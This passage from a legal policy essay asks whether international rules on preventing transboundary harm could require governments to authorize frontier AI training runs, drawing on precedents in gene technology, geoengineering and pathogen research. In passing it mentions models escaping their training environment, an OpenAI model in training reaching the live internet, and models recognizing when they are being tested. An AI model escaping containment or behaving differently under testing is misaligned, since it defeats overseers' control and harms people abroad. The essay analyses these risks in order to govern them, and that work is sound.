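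The United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest producers of genetically modified crops, never joined the Protocol. They brought a case at the World Trade Organization over European delays in approving such crops. In 2006 the panel declined to take the Protocol into account because not every member of the organization was bound by it. It also declined to decide whether precaution had become a principle of general international law. Europe's treaty-based view of the technology therefore carried little weight against the main exporters.

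### The Lugano Convention, which never took effect

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993), known as the Lugano Convention, came closest to naming gene technology as a hazardous activity. It makes the operator of a "dangerous activity" liable for the resulting damage. Professional work with genetically modified organisms counts as dangerous if the organism's properties, the modification and the working conditions create a significant risk. The same clause covers work with micro-organisms such as those that cause disease, so it would have applied to many pathogen laboratories. The convention does not treat every use of a technology it names as dangerous, which is close to the ILC's later view that risk depends on the application and the context.

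Under the Lugano Convention, an operator escapes liability by proving that someone else caused the damage deliberately, despite safety measures appropriate to the activity. An operator with poor security would therefore remain liable if a thief stole a virus and released it. A similar rule for AI would make a developer liable for some deliberate misuse of its model, whereas the ILC's stockpile example puts deliberate attacks outside the Prevention Articles. But the Convention covers only damage that results from the hazardous properties of a substance, organism or waste, and software is none of these.

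Under Article 35 of the Council of Europe text, a country could reserve the right to excuse an operator who proved that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is close to the ILC's test of what a properly informed observer ought to have known, but it puts the burden of proof on the operator.

The Lugano Convention needed three ratifications to enter into force and has none. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage* lists nine signatures, the last by Portugal in 1997. European Union law kept the classification in a 2004 directive, which makes operators responsible, without proof of fault, for certain environmental damage from listed activities, including the contained use and deliberate release of genetically modified organisms.

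### A definition that the ILC did not keep

Julio Barboza, then the ILC's special rapporteur, also used the draft rules behind the Lugano Convention to write a provisional definition of activities involving risk. His *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (Barboza, 1990) proposed defining these activities mainly by the dangerous substances they involve, with separate entries for dangerous genetically altered organisms and dangerous micro-organisms. He saw a practical advantage in this because anyone handling a listed substance would know they had to examine the risk.

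Barboza noted that "substances" could be read broadly enough to mean "anything used in the activity". That phrase alone could include model weights, but his examples were radiation, organisms and chemicals. He also did not treat the use of a listed substance as enough for an activity to be covered. An explosives factory far from any border might endanger people nearby without creating a significant risk to another country. Distance gives much less protection against a model with internet access.

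The ILC dropped this approach and relied on the four tests of Article 1. Its commentary still mentions the Lugano Convention in a footnote on how states can specify activities by agreement. The footnote takes waste installations and dangerous substances from the convention as examples, but leaves out the clause on organisms. The ILC thus had a text available that would have named gene technology as risky, and chose a general definition that names no technology.

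The Prevention Articles later had a minor role in talks on gene technology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprinted them for experts negotiating liability rules under the Cartagena Protocol. The secretariat circulated the compilation for information, which does not show that any government thought the Articles already covered modified organisms.

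### Iron in the ocean and the London Protocol

Geoengineering means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting sunlight. Ocean fertilization was one of the first methods that governments tried to control. It involves scattering iron or another nutrient in the sea so that plankton grow, absorb carbon dioxide and sink. It may also disrupt food webs and cause harmful algal blooms. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to fertilize waters near the Galápagos Islands.

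The parties to two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, already met regularly. In 2008 they resolved that ocean fertilization should not be allowed except for legitimate scientific research, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a page by the UN's shipping agency, the IMO. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects qualify. By then scientists had run about a dozen small experiments at sea, which gave little information about effects on the scale companies had in mind.

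In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to make these controls binding. It defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate intervention that has "the potential to result in deleterious effects", so the definition doesn't require proof of damage. Under the new Article 6bis, parties must not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for an activity listed in Annex 4 unless the list provides for a permit. An application would need a risk assessment, and the rules provide for consulting countries whose waters the activity may affect.

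Article 6bis restricts the activities listed in Annex 4, although the IMO page describes the annex as a list of permitted methods. Ocean fertilization is still the only activity listed. In 2023 the parties stated that four other techniques that had been studied could have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, but they have not extended the list. The ILC expected this kind of delay when it decided against a list of hazardous activities.

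The amendment is not in force. As of August 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* listed nine acceptances, the first from the United Kingdom in June 2016 and the latest from Croatia in May 2025. An amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the parties accept it, a rule that the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* quotes for an earlier change. The Protocol has more than 50 parties, so the amendment needs at least 34 acceptances. In 2025 the parties drew up a work plan to increase ratifications, according to an IMO statement.

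### Decisions under the Biological Diversity Convention

In 2008, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilization until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters. In 2010 they extended the request to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. The 2010 decision exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific data and thoroughly assess the possible effects beforehand.

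The exemption for research also requires those studies to comply with Article 3 of the convention, which contains the no-harm rule, so research had to meet a rule of general law. But the decision invites governments to consider its guidance, and many lawyers call it a moratorium only in a loose sense. Attempts to go further have mostly failed. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, recounts that Switzerland withdrew a proposal on research at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 after African countries objected, and that an effort later that year to condemn rogue experiments in a decision under the convention reportedly failed too.

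The United States and Canada created a firmer duty much earlier, in 1975, when they agreed to notify each other before carrying out weather modification of mutual interest, which includes activities within 200 miles of their border. They could agree to this without accepting that cloud seeding was dangerous.

### Three readings of the duty to prevent harm from solar geoengineering

Sulyok argues that states do not need a new treaty to limit solar radiation modification (SRM), which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The best-known version is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would continually spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, and a sudden stop could cause temperatures to jump. In Sulyok's view, the customary duty of prevention already applies to these risks, before any harm occurs. How far it limits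 the technology depends on which of three readings states adopt:

- **A ban in advance.** States must forgo a technology that is incompatible with the duty. At a minimum, they could not deploy SRM as long as they could not exclude harm to other countries with certainty.
- **Development within legal safeguards.** States may proceed if they meet conditions such as an impact assessment, full disclosure and caution. The ILC recommended these three for large-scale modification of the atmosphere in its non-binding guidelines of 2021. This reading assumes that SRM can work without harming other countries, which some scientists dispute.
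- **Regulation of side-effects.** States may develop SRM even if they expect it to cause harm, provided that they take reasonable steps to reduce the harm and deal with what remains.

Sulyok rejects the third reading because it leaves almost nothing of the duty to prevent harm. Sulyok draws one argument from the Bosnian Genocide case, in which the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state cannot have met a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. The comparison is weaker than it looks because international law prohibits genocide outright, while the duty to prevent transboundary harm applies mostly to lawful activities.

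That difference also counts against the first reading, since under the ILC's commentary, failing to meet the duty of prevention does not make the activity itself unlawful. Sulyok's argument relies on customary law rather than the Prevention Articles, so the commentary does not conclusively refute it, but the commentary describes the same duty.

According to Sulyok, no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty where no material harm had occurred. In 2015, however, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along a river without first assessing its effects on Nicaragua, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The Court faulted the missing assessment and did not declare the road unlawful, so the case contradicts Sulyok's claim only if procedural duties count.

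The second reading also suits AI training best. Spraying particles changes other countries' climates whenever it works as intended, whereas a training run that goes to plan injures nobody. The argument for a ban depends on harm being practically unavoidable, and few people would say that of an individual run. Sulyok cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent for banning technologies in advance, but the Act prohibits particular practices, such as some forms of social scoring, not the training of frontier models. The EU also imposed those bans through legislation, without relying on the customary duty.

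Another of Sulyok's arguments applies more easily to AI training. States could not escape the duty by signing a permissive SRM treaty among themselves, because a treaty cannot oblige other countries to bear harm without their consent. Likewise, if the duty covers frontier training, an agreement between the United States and China on how to run it would not cancel what either owes Kenya or Brazil.

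Solar radiation modification (SRM) is probably the best candidate for being classified as hazardous under general law alone, because the particles it releases would physically cause the harm, and the harm would plainly cross borders. Even so, governments have acted through specific measures. In January 2023, after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, the Mexican government announced a national ban on such experiments.

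### Review of dangerous pathogen experiments

Pathogen research resembles frontier training more closely than the other two technologies do. The work takes place in a building, usually for a beneficial purpose, and the danger is that something escapes or that someone misuses the results. However, there is better evidence of accidents in pathogen research than in frontier training. In 1978 smallpox virus from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught the SARS virus at work, and it spread to other people, one of whom died.

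The present system of review began with experiments that had caused no illness. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then paused such work for a year. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review process.

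A broader US policy of May 2024 set out a review process that a government could adapt to AI. The lead researcher first judges whether a proposed experiment falls into one of two categories, the more dangerous of which covers work that could reasonably be expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The researcher's institution checks that judgement and informs the funding agency. If the work is in the more dangerous category, a department-level panel then weighs the risks and benefits, and the work cannot start until the agency approves it with a plan for reducing the risk.

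Reviewers have to make this decision before the altered virus exists, just as a government would have to assess a training run before the model is finished. But reviewers have more information than an AI regulator would, because they know the parent virus, the planned mutations and often the effects of similar changes. An AI developer cannot list in advance the abilities that training will produce.

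The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. It suspended federal funding for such research until the new policy was ready, and ended funding for it in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. The 120 days passed without a replacement, so for a time the United States had a strict classification but no settled procedure for applying it.

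Both the 2024 policy and the order work mainly through conditions on federal funding. Universities depend on federal grants, so the threat of losing them is effective, but most frontier AI developers pay for training with private capital. The order asked for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding. Some binding rules already apply regardless of who funds the work. American law requires laboratories to register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to obtain approval for a few restricted experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug used against it. Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens. These laws resemble the prior authorization in Article 6, and the licensing that some people propose for AI, more closely than funding conditions do.

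International rules are much weaker. The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued only non-binding guidance, including its laboratory biosafety manual and its 2024 guidance on laboratory security against theft and misuse. The manual's fourth edition (2020) moved away from fixed safety levels for each kind of pathogen. Laboratories are now supposed to choose precautions based on how likely an accident is and how bad its consequences would be. The ILC combined probability and magnitude in the same way in Article 2(a).

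Smallpox is the exception. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the live virus, and they submit their research proposals to a WHO committee for approval. This arrangement depends on the virus having disappeared everywhere else. Nobody could set up the same system for model weights once copies were circulating.

Other countries usually learn about dangerous pathogen work late, if at all. The International Health Regulations, a binding WHO instrument, require a government to report an event within 24 hours of assessing it as a possible international health emergency, but an experiment does not trigger that duty unless it leads to an outbreak. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange annual declarations about their highest-containment laboratories, but many do not submit them.

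### When the hazard is a research paper

In one case, the Dutch government controlled information about a virus separately from the virus itself. It required Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch bird flu team, to obtain an export licence under EU rules against the spread of weapons technology before sending his manuscript to an American journal. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the requirement was lawful.

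The Dutch case is the closest of these precedents to the release of model weights, because a file crossed the border. It supports national export controls on such files but gives little support to applying the Prevention Articles, because the government feared that someone would use the method as a weapon, and nobody suggested that writing the paper was a hazardous activity with physical consequences abroad.

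### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of experts classifying something as hazardous before it exists. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, as gloves do, and living things use only one of the two. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, but nobody has made a living mirror cell.

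In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had earlier worked towards making mirror cells. They argued that immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria, so the bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without triggering a normal defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not be able to infect them either. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away.

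One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Since then, much of the disagreement has been about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, and most researchers want that work to continue. It is harder to decide whether research should extend to a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. A mirror ribosome would help produce mirror-image molecules in bulk, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a whole mirror cell.

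It is similarly hard to decide which stage of AI development is the hazardous activity. Pretraining, like building a mirror ribosome, may endanger nobody by itself and still be the hardest step towards something dangerous. The mirror bacteria debate shows that experts can agree on a danger from theory and indirect evidence alone. It has produced voluntary restraint and recommendations to funders, but no treaty on mirror life.

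### The three technologies beside AI training

The table sets out the main arrangements for each technology. Its entries for AI training refer to the training itself, not to release.

| | Gene technology | Geoengineering | Pathogen research | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical agent | A living modified organism | Iron, particles or other matter in the sea or air | A virus, bacterium or toxin | None of its own; the model acts through machines |
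| Containment | Laboratory or greenhouse; little after release | None once deployed; trials can be small | Sealed laboratory and trained staff | Isolated computers and restricted access |
| Who decides | National regulators; the importing country for a first release there | National authorities; treaty parties choose which methods to list | Institutions, funders and regulators; a WHO committee for live smallpox virus | Mainly the developer, within any national AI rules |
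| Permission first? | Usually for release; in many countries also for riskier contained work | For ocean fertilization under the 2013 amendment, once in force; otherwise national law | For some pathogens and for high-risk experiments with public funding | No treaty requires it; national rules differ |
| International notice | Before a first export for release; after approval of crops for food or feed | Consultation under the London rules; advance notice between the United States and Canada | Mostly after an outbreak; annual declarations about some laboratories | No AI treaty requires it before training |

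### What the precedents support

A government could treat frontier training as hazardous without waiting for a disaster. Regulators acted on gene technology when the danger was hypothetical, and the London Protocol's parties acted on the potential for harm. A cautious classification also need not be permanent, since the National Institutes of Health relaxed the early rules on gene technology as experience accumulated.

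The precedents give much less support to classifying an activity as hazardous under general law alone. Every control that took effect came from a treaty, a statute, a funding condition or scientists' own restraint. The no-harm rule plays only a background role, as in the 2010 decision on geoengineering, and the Prevention Articles hardly appear at all. The Articles may still apply, since states may have preferred detailed rules to a general duty. But a state that invoked them against another state's training run would be asking for a classification based on general law alone, which nobody obtained for modified crops or ocean fertilization.

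The precedents also do not help show that AI training meets the requirement of physical consequences. Each of the three technologies involves a material agent that officials can list, lock up or stop at a border, and the Cartagena Protocol does not cover genetic information outside a living organism. Comparing a model to a virus or a cloud of particles assumes the physical link that is in dispute, so those who argue that the Articles cover training have to rely on what a running model can do to machines abroad.

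A new treaty that named frontier training would avoid that dispute for the countries that joined it, but the history of the existing treaties suggests that the most important countries might not join. The United States has not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity or either of the two protocols, and most frontier training takes place there or in China.

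## What prior authorization would require of a training run

If the Prevention Articles cover a frontier training run, Articles 5, 6 and 7 require the state of origin to learn of the run, obtain an assessment of the harm it could do in other countries, and decide whether to permit it, all before the run starts. These duties are central to the text, since the International Law Commission's general commentary places prevention "in the context of authorization and regulation" of hazardous activities. The commentary's examples are production plants, motorways and runways, so applying it to a training run requires inference at almost every step.

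### Finding out which runs are planned

Article 5 requires states to take the legislative, administrative or other action the Articles call for, including setting up "suitable monitoring mechanisms". The ILC meant the inspections that states generally make of hazardous activities, and a state may set these up before it has approved any activity (commentary to Article 5, paragraphs 2 and 4). The duty to require authorization under Article 6 includes finding out about risky activities (commentary to Article 6, paragraph 2), so a government must look for such activities as well as process the applications it receives.

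*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how a government could look for training runs. Companies would report planned frontier runs, large data centres and large computing jobs abroad. Later, auditors of the biggest data centres would receive anonymized usage reports. In one proposed method, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing. Like a compute threshold, this method could miss a short but dangerous reinforcement learning run.

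A government cannot excuse itself by saying that its laws give no agency power over training. In the Alabama case, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient (paragraph 9 of the commentary to Article 3). By the same reasoning, a state of origin without a licensing law for hazardous training would have to pass one.

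### What counts as permission

Paragraph 1 of the commentary to Article 6 defines authorization as "granting permission by governmental authorities to conduct an activity". States may choose the form of authorization, so a government could license each run, issue one permit for a class of similar runs, or add conditions to a data centre's operating licence. It could let a minister, an existing regulator or a new agency decide.

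The state must require permission before the activity begins, and under Article 7 it must base any decision on that permission on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. Even a thorough assessment would not be enough if it considered only the country's own residents.

Some American proposals would license the company instead of the training run. The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) announces a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. A charter could count as authorization under Article 6 if it specified the kinds of training the company could do and the government had assessed the harm those runs might do abroad. Certifying only that the company is well managed would not be enough, because Article 7 bases the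 decision on the harm "caused by that activity".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closer to prior authorization. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. This would be prior authorization of a training run only if the department could reject a plan. If not, its decision about the model would come after training.

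### What the risk assessment would contain

Developers could write their own assessments. The ILC let states decide who writes them and observed that operators normally do so under government guidelines. However, it presumed that the state would designate an authority, "whether or not governmental", to evaluate the assessment on the government's behalf, and that the state would accept responsibility for the authority's conclusions (paragraph 5 of the commentary to Article 7). The operator is also expected to pay for prevention.

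Article 7 requires the risk assessment to evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states, but does not specify what else it must contain. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice let each state decide what the assessment must contain, but held that it must be done before the project begins and that monitoring must continue, where necessary, throughout the project's life.

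The commentary cites one treaty that covers impact assessment in detail, the 1991 Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (the Espoo Convention). It requires assessment before "major decisions being taken and commitments made", according to a brochure by UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe. Its Appendix II lists nine items that the assessment documentation must contain. The convention does not cover AI training, but the list is a usable model. The right-hand column is a suggested adaptation of each item to a training run.

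| Item in the Espoo appendix | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Planned compute, data, training methods, tools, location and intended uses, including internal use |
| Reasonable alternatives, including no action | A smaller run, simulated tools instead of real ones, an existing model, or no run |
| The environment likely to be affected | Kinds of foreign systems the model could reach, such as power grids and hospitals, and the people who depend on them |
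| Potential impact and its significance | Ways the model could cause physical harm abroad, with an estimated probability and severity for each |
| Measures to reduce the impact | Isolation of the training environment, limits on access, protection of the weights, means of stopping the run |
| Predictive methods, assumptions and data | Forecasts of the model's abilities, results from earlier models, and every assumption about containment |
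| Gaps in knowledge and uncertainties | Abilities nobody can forecast, weaknesses in the tests, signs that models recognize when someone is testing them |
| Monitoring, management and later analysis | Tests at checkpoints, review of the model's actions, incident reports, a comparison of predictions with results |
| A non-technical summary | An account that ministers, foreign governments and the public can follow |

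The item on affected environments is harder to complete for a model than for a refinery, whose assessor can map the river downstream. An assessor of a training run would have to start with the systems the model could attack and then identify which countries use them.

The item on alternatives is likely to cause the most argument. A developer could write under "no action" that a competitor would train a similar model anyway. This may be true, and the authority could consider it when judging how much good a refusal would do. But it does not reduce the harm that the developer's own run might cause, which Article 7 requires the assessment to examine.

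The items on assumptions and gaps may be the most useful. OpenAI mistakenly assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet. If it had been required to report that assumption to an authority, the authority could have asked who had tested it and how, though its staff might still have missed the flaw.

### One run from plan to internal use

Suppose a developer plans to pretrain a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, give it reinforcement learning on programming tasks with another 10^26, and then let its staff use it. Its offices and data centre are in the same country, so it applies to that country's AI authority for permission. If pretraining and the later stages count as one activity, the developer needs permission before pretraining. If pretraining counts as a separate and harmless activity, the developer doesn't need permission until it is about to let the model act.

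The authority spends two months evaluating the assessment, which indicates a risk of significant harm abroad. The government then has to notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their answers. The procedure could take eight months, longer than the training itself. The developer can avoid much of the delay by applying while it is still building the data centre, but it may not have chosen its reinforcement learning methods by then.

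A staged permit deals with both problems. The authority allows pretraining but requires the developer to stop and report at a set point. The developer can begin reinforcement learning only after the authority has examined tests of the pretrained model and consented in writing. Nuclear regulators use such "hold points" while reactors are being built and commissioned. The government would still have to assess the whole project at the start and notify other states of it, since approving the stages one at a time could hide the risk of the finished model.

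The permit might carry these conditions:

- The model trains without a route to the live internet, and outside testers try to break out of the environment first.
- The developer tests checkpoints at set intervals and pauses if the model exceeds a stated level of ability at cyberattacks.
- Compute stays within the amounts in the application.
- The developer encrypts the weights and restricts access to named staff.
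- If the model contacts an outside system, the developer stops the run and informs the authority within 24 hours.
- Internal use begins with a small group, and the model cannot alter the company's training code or security systems.
- The permit expires after a year.

The authority could enforce some of these limits through the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would perform very large training runs only with a cryptographic licence, which a developer could obtain by passing an audit. The authority could also require its digital signature for a particular run. Such chips could limit compute, but they would not show whether the model's test environment had a hole in it.

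The commentary to Article 5 also cites letting "persons concerned" make representations as an example of a suitable measure. The authority could publish the non-technical summary and invite objections from hospitals and electricity companies. Under Article 15, it would have to hear objectors abroad on the same terms as domestic ones, unless the states concerned had agreed otherwise.

### Changes that need fresh permission

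The developer would need new authorization for any "major change" to the run (Article 6(1)(b)). The commentary applies this to planned changes that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. Its examples include extra production capacity, the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, and rerouting a motorway or runway (paragraph 5). Four changes to the hypothetical run can be compared with these examples.

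Tripling the compute for reinforcement learning resembles adding production capacity and would probably count as a change that requires authorization, while a 2% overrun would not. The Articles set no threshold, so the authority should specify one in the permit.

A new reinforcement learning stage can be a major change even if it uses little compute. For example, training a programming model to break into computer networks would change the nature of the risk. More practice on the same programming tasks would be easier to treat as part of the original plan.

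Giving the model internet access or powerful new tools is the clearest case of a change that would require new authorization, because it determines which outsiders the model could harm. The developer would need that authorization even if the weights had not changed since the last approved test.

The risk from wider internal use depends more on what the model is allowed to do than on how many people use it. Expanding access from 20 engineers to 2,000 may add little risk if the model only answers questions. Letting it edit the training code or start experiments without review adds much more risk, even with one user.

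Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Article 6 requires only a judgement about whether the change may affect the risk, not a definition of self-improvement. An agent that chooses and launches training experiments by itself probably makes a major change, while one whose suggestions engineers check probably does not. Developers would still want the distinction set out in writing before they started.

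American legislators have faced the same need. The section-by-section summary of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a House discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the terms the draft defines.

The rule on major changes does not fit an unexpected new ability well, because the commentary refers to planned changes. The state would still have its continuing duty to prevent harm, but a developer that followed its approved plan would have no clear obligation to apply again. The permit therefore needs a condition, like the second one above, that requires the developer to pause when test results pass a stated level.

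### Runs already under way and withdrawal of permission

Article 6(2) extends the requirement to activities that began before the state accepted the Articles. The ILC thought it might be unreasonable to demand immediate compliance, so it allowed operators a suitable period to adjust. Meanwhile, the state decides whether the activity may continue. The ILC assumed that a state that refuses permission would stop the activity (paragraph 6).

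A transition period that suits a chemical plant could exempt a training run altogether, because a developer with a year to comply could finish a four-month run before anyone reviewed it. A government could avoid this by setting a shorter period, or by reviewing the finished model's internal use as a continuation of the same activity.

The Sanders–Casar bill takes the stricter option. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twice that, so the pause would cover systems well below the late-2026 frontier. Article 6(2) would allow such a pause but does not require one.

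If a developer breaks the terms of its permit, Article 6(3) requires the state to take appropriate action, "including where necessary terminating the authorization". The government may choose a milder response first. For a late report, it might impose a fine or require more frequent tests. If the developer concealed a model's escape from the training environment, the government could end the run and prohibit the activity altogether, an option that paragraph 8 of the commentary expressly mentions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests short licences because the authority could then end permission by declining to renew it.

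The weights still exist after a run ends, so the permit would have to specify whether to delete them, store them encrypted or transfer them to a secure site. OpenAI encrypted its prototype on its own initiative after the Hugging Face incident, but under a permit the authority could order encryption and inspect the result.

### Whether lighter systems would be enough

Several systems that fall short of a licence could still do part of the work that Articles 6 and 7 require.

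Notification alone does not meet Article 6, because no authority has granted permission if a developer may start as soon as it has sent a form. A rule that made the developer wait and let the government object would come closer. Under American drug law, for example, a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the trial on hold. Because states may choose the form of authorization, silence could plausibly count as permission, but only if the government had reviewed the risk assessment, since Article 7 requires a decision based on it.

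A power to block dangerous models would help a state meet its general duty of prevention, but it too would not replace prior authorization. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. With such a power, the government could stop a model it knew about, but developers could lawfully begin a training run without its permission.

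Self-certification more clearly fails to count as prior authorization, because the developer gives itself permission. A company safety case is more useful. Belfield suggests that developers submit one before a frontier run, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, security and planned tests. It could serve as the assessment under Article 7 if it covered harm abroad, but it would become part of an authorization only if a public authority evaluated it and decided whether to allow the run.

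Whether an outside auditor's approval could count as prior authorization is a harder question, because the ILC allowed a non-governmental body to evaluate the risk assessment. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) provides for licensed independent verification organizations, which would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Such a review does not by itself authorize a particular training run. If a law required an auditor to approve each run, gave that approval legal effect and let the government overrule it, the arrangement might qualify as prior authorization, and the state would then be responsible for the auditor's mistakes.

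Approval before deployment comes too late to prevent harm during training. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme. It sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The fine is a strong incentive to cooperate, but a model that escaped during reinforcement learning would have done its damage before the deployment rule applied.

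### The dispute over licensing training

Supporters of licensing argue that the danger begins during development and that developers should not be the only judges of it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) call for auditing from the earliest stages, partly because companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods without outside scrutiny. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance of risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

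*Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)* uses American regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as a model for AI regulation. It considers requiring approval before training, before the release of weights and before access through a hosted service, and concludes that such a system would be constitutional. The aircraft comparison fits release better than training, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a design and then the manufacture of duplicates, whereas the risky part of AI development may be making the first copy.

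Critics doubt that governments have the expertise to review training runs. Lorica, who prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector, finds it more practical to require tests of internal models before developers use them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. This is a serious objection because the people best able to judge a new training method often work for the company that invented it. A government could hire some of them or rely on outside specialists, as Article 7 permits. Under paragraph 17 of the commentary to Article 3, a good government needs enough resources to maintain an adequate administration for controlling hazardous activities, and the United States and China could hardly claim to lack the money.

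A competent regulator can still approve the wrong things. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal compliance coexisted with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A licensing office that only checked whether developers had filled in all nine items could repeat this failure. Kierans and colleagues recommend that companies document how they dealt with emerging risks and why they made their trade-offs, so inspectors could at least check those records against what happened.

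The objection about delay is harder to answer. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because developers already plan these runs carefully and only a few companies can carry them out, once or twice a year. That frequency now looks too low. Anthropic alone released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and a single model may go through several rounds of reinforcement learning. If every round needed a new six-month consultation, licensing would stop most frontier work for long periods. A permit for a defined series of runs would avoid much of this delay, provided that each run stayed within the conditions the authority had assessed.

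Delay also worries people who think other countries would keep training. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This objection is weaker against permits, because they let approved runs continue.

Licensing could also entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, oppose requiring licences to build powerful AI, partly because such restrictions reduce competition and leave many users dependent on a few models. Belfield replies that a compute threshold exempts small developers, and that compliance would cost little compared with a frontier run. This reply works for permits tied to the riskiest runs, but not for a charter that every AI company must hold, and it weakens if the threshold stays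 fixed while large runs become cheaper. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would let the new department adjust its threshold as the technology advances.

The most fundamental objection is that nobody knows before training what the model will be able to do. Belfield largely accepts this and uses compute as a proxy. He proposes starting with notice of planned runs, then adding risk assessments and, as the risks grow, approval of particular runs. Release would require a separate decision. Only the approval stage would satisfy Article 6 for a run that the Articles already cover.

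Prior authorization can still be useful when a model's abilities are uncertain, though a single decision at the start is unreliable. The FDA allows drug trials in people before anyone knows whether the drug is safe, beginning with small doses and few participants. An authority could similarly permit a stage of training whose risks the developer can contain, and require evidence from that stage before permitting the next. This depends on the containment working and on tests revealing dangerous abilities in time, and the 2026 incidents give reason to doubt both. When neither condition holds, the authority should refuse the next stage.

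Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. By November, Wilkins described the bill as gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, but could not say whether more moderate Democrats would back it.

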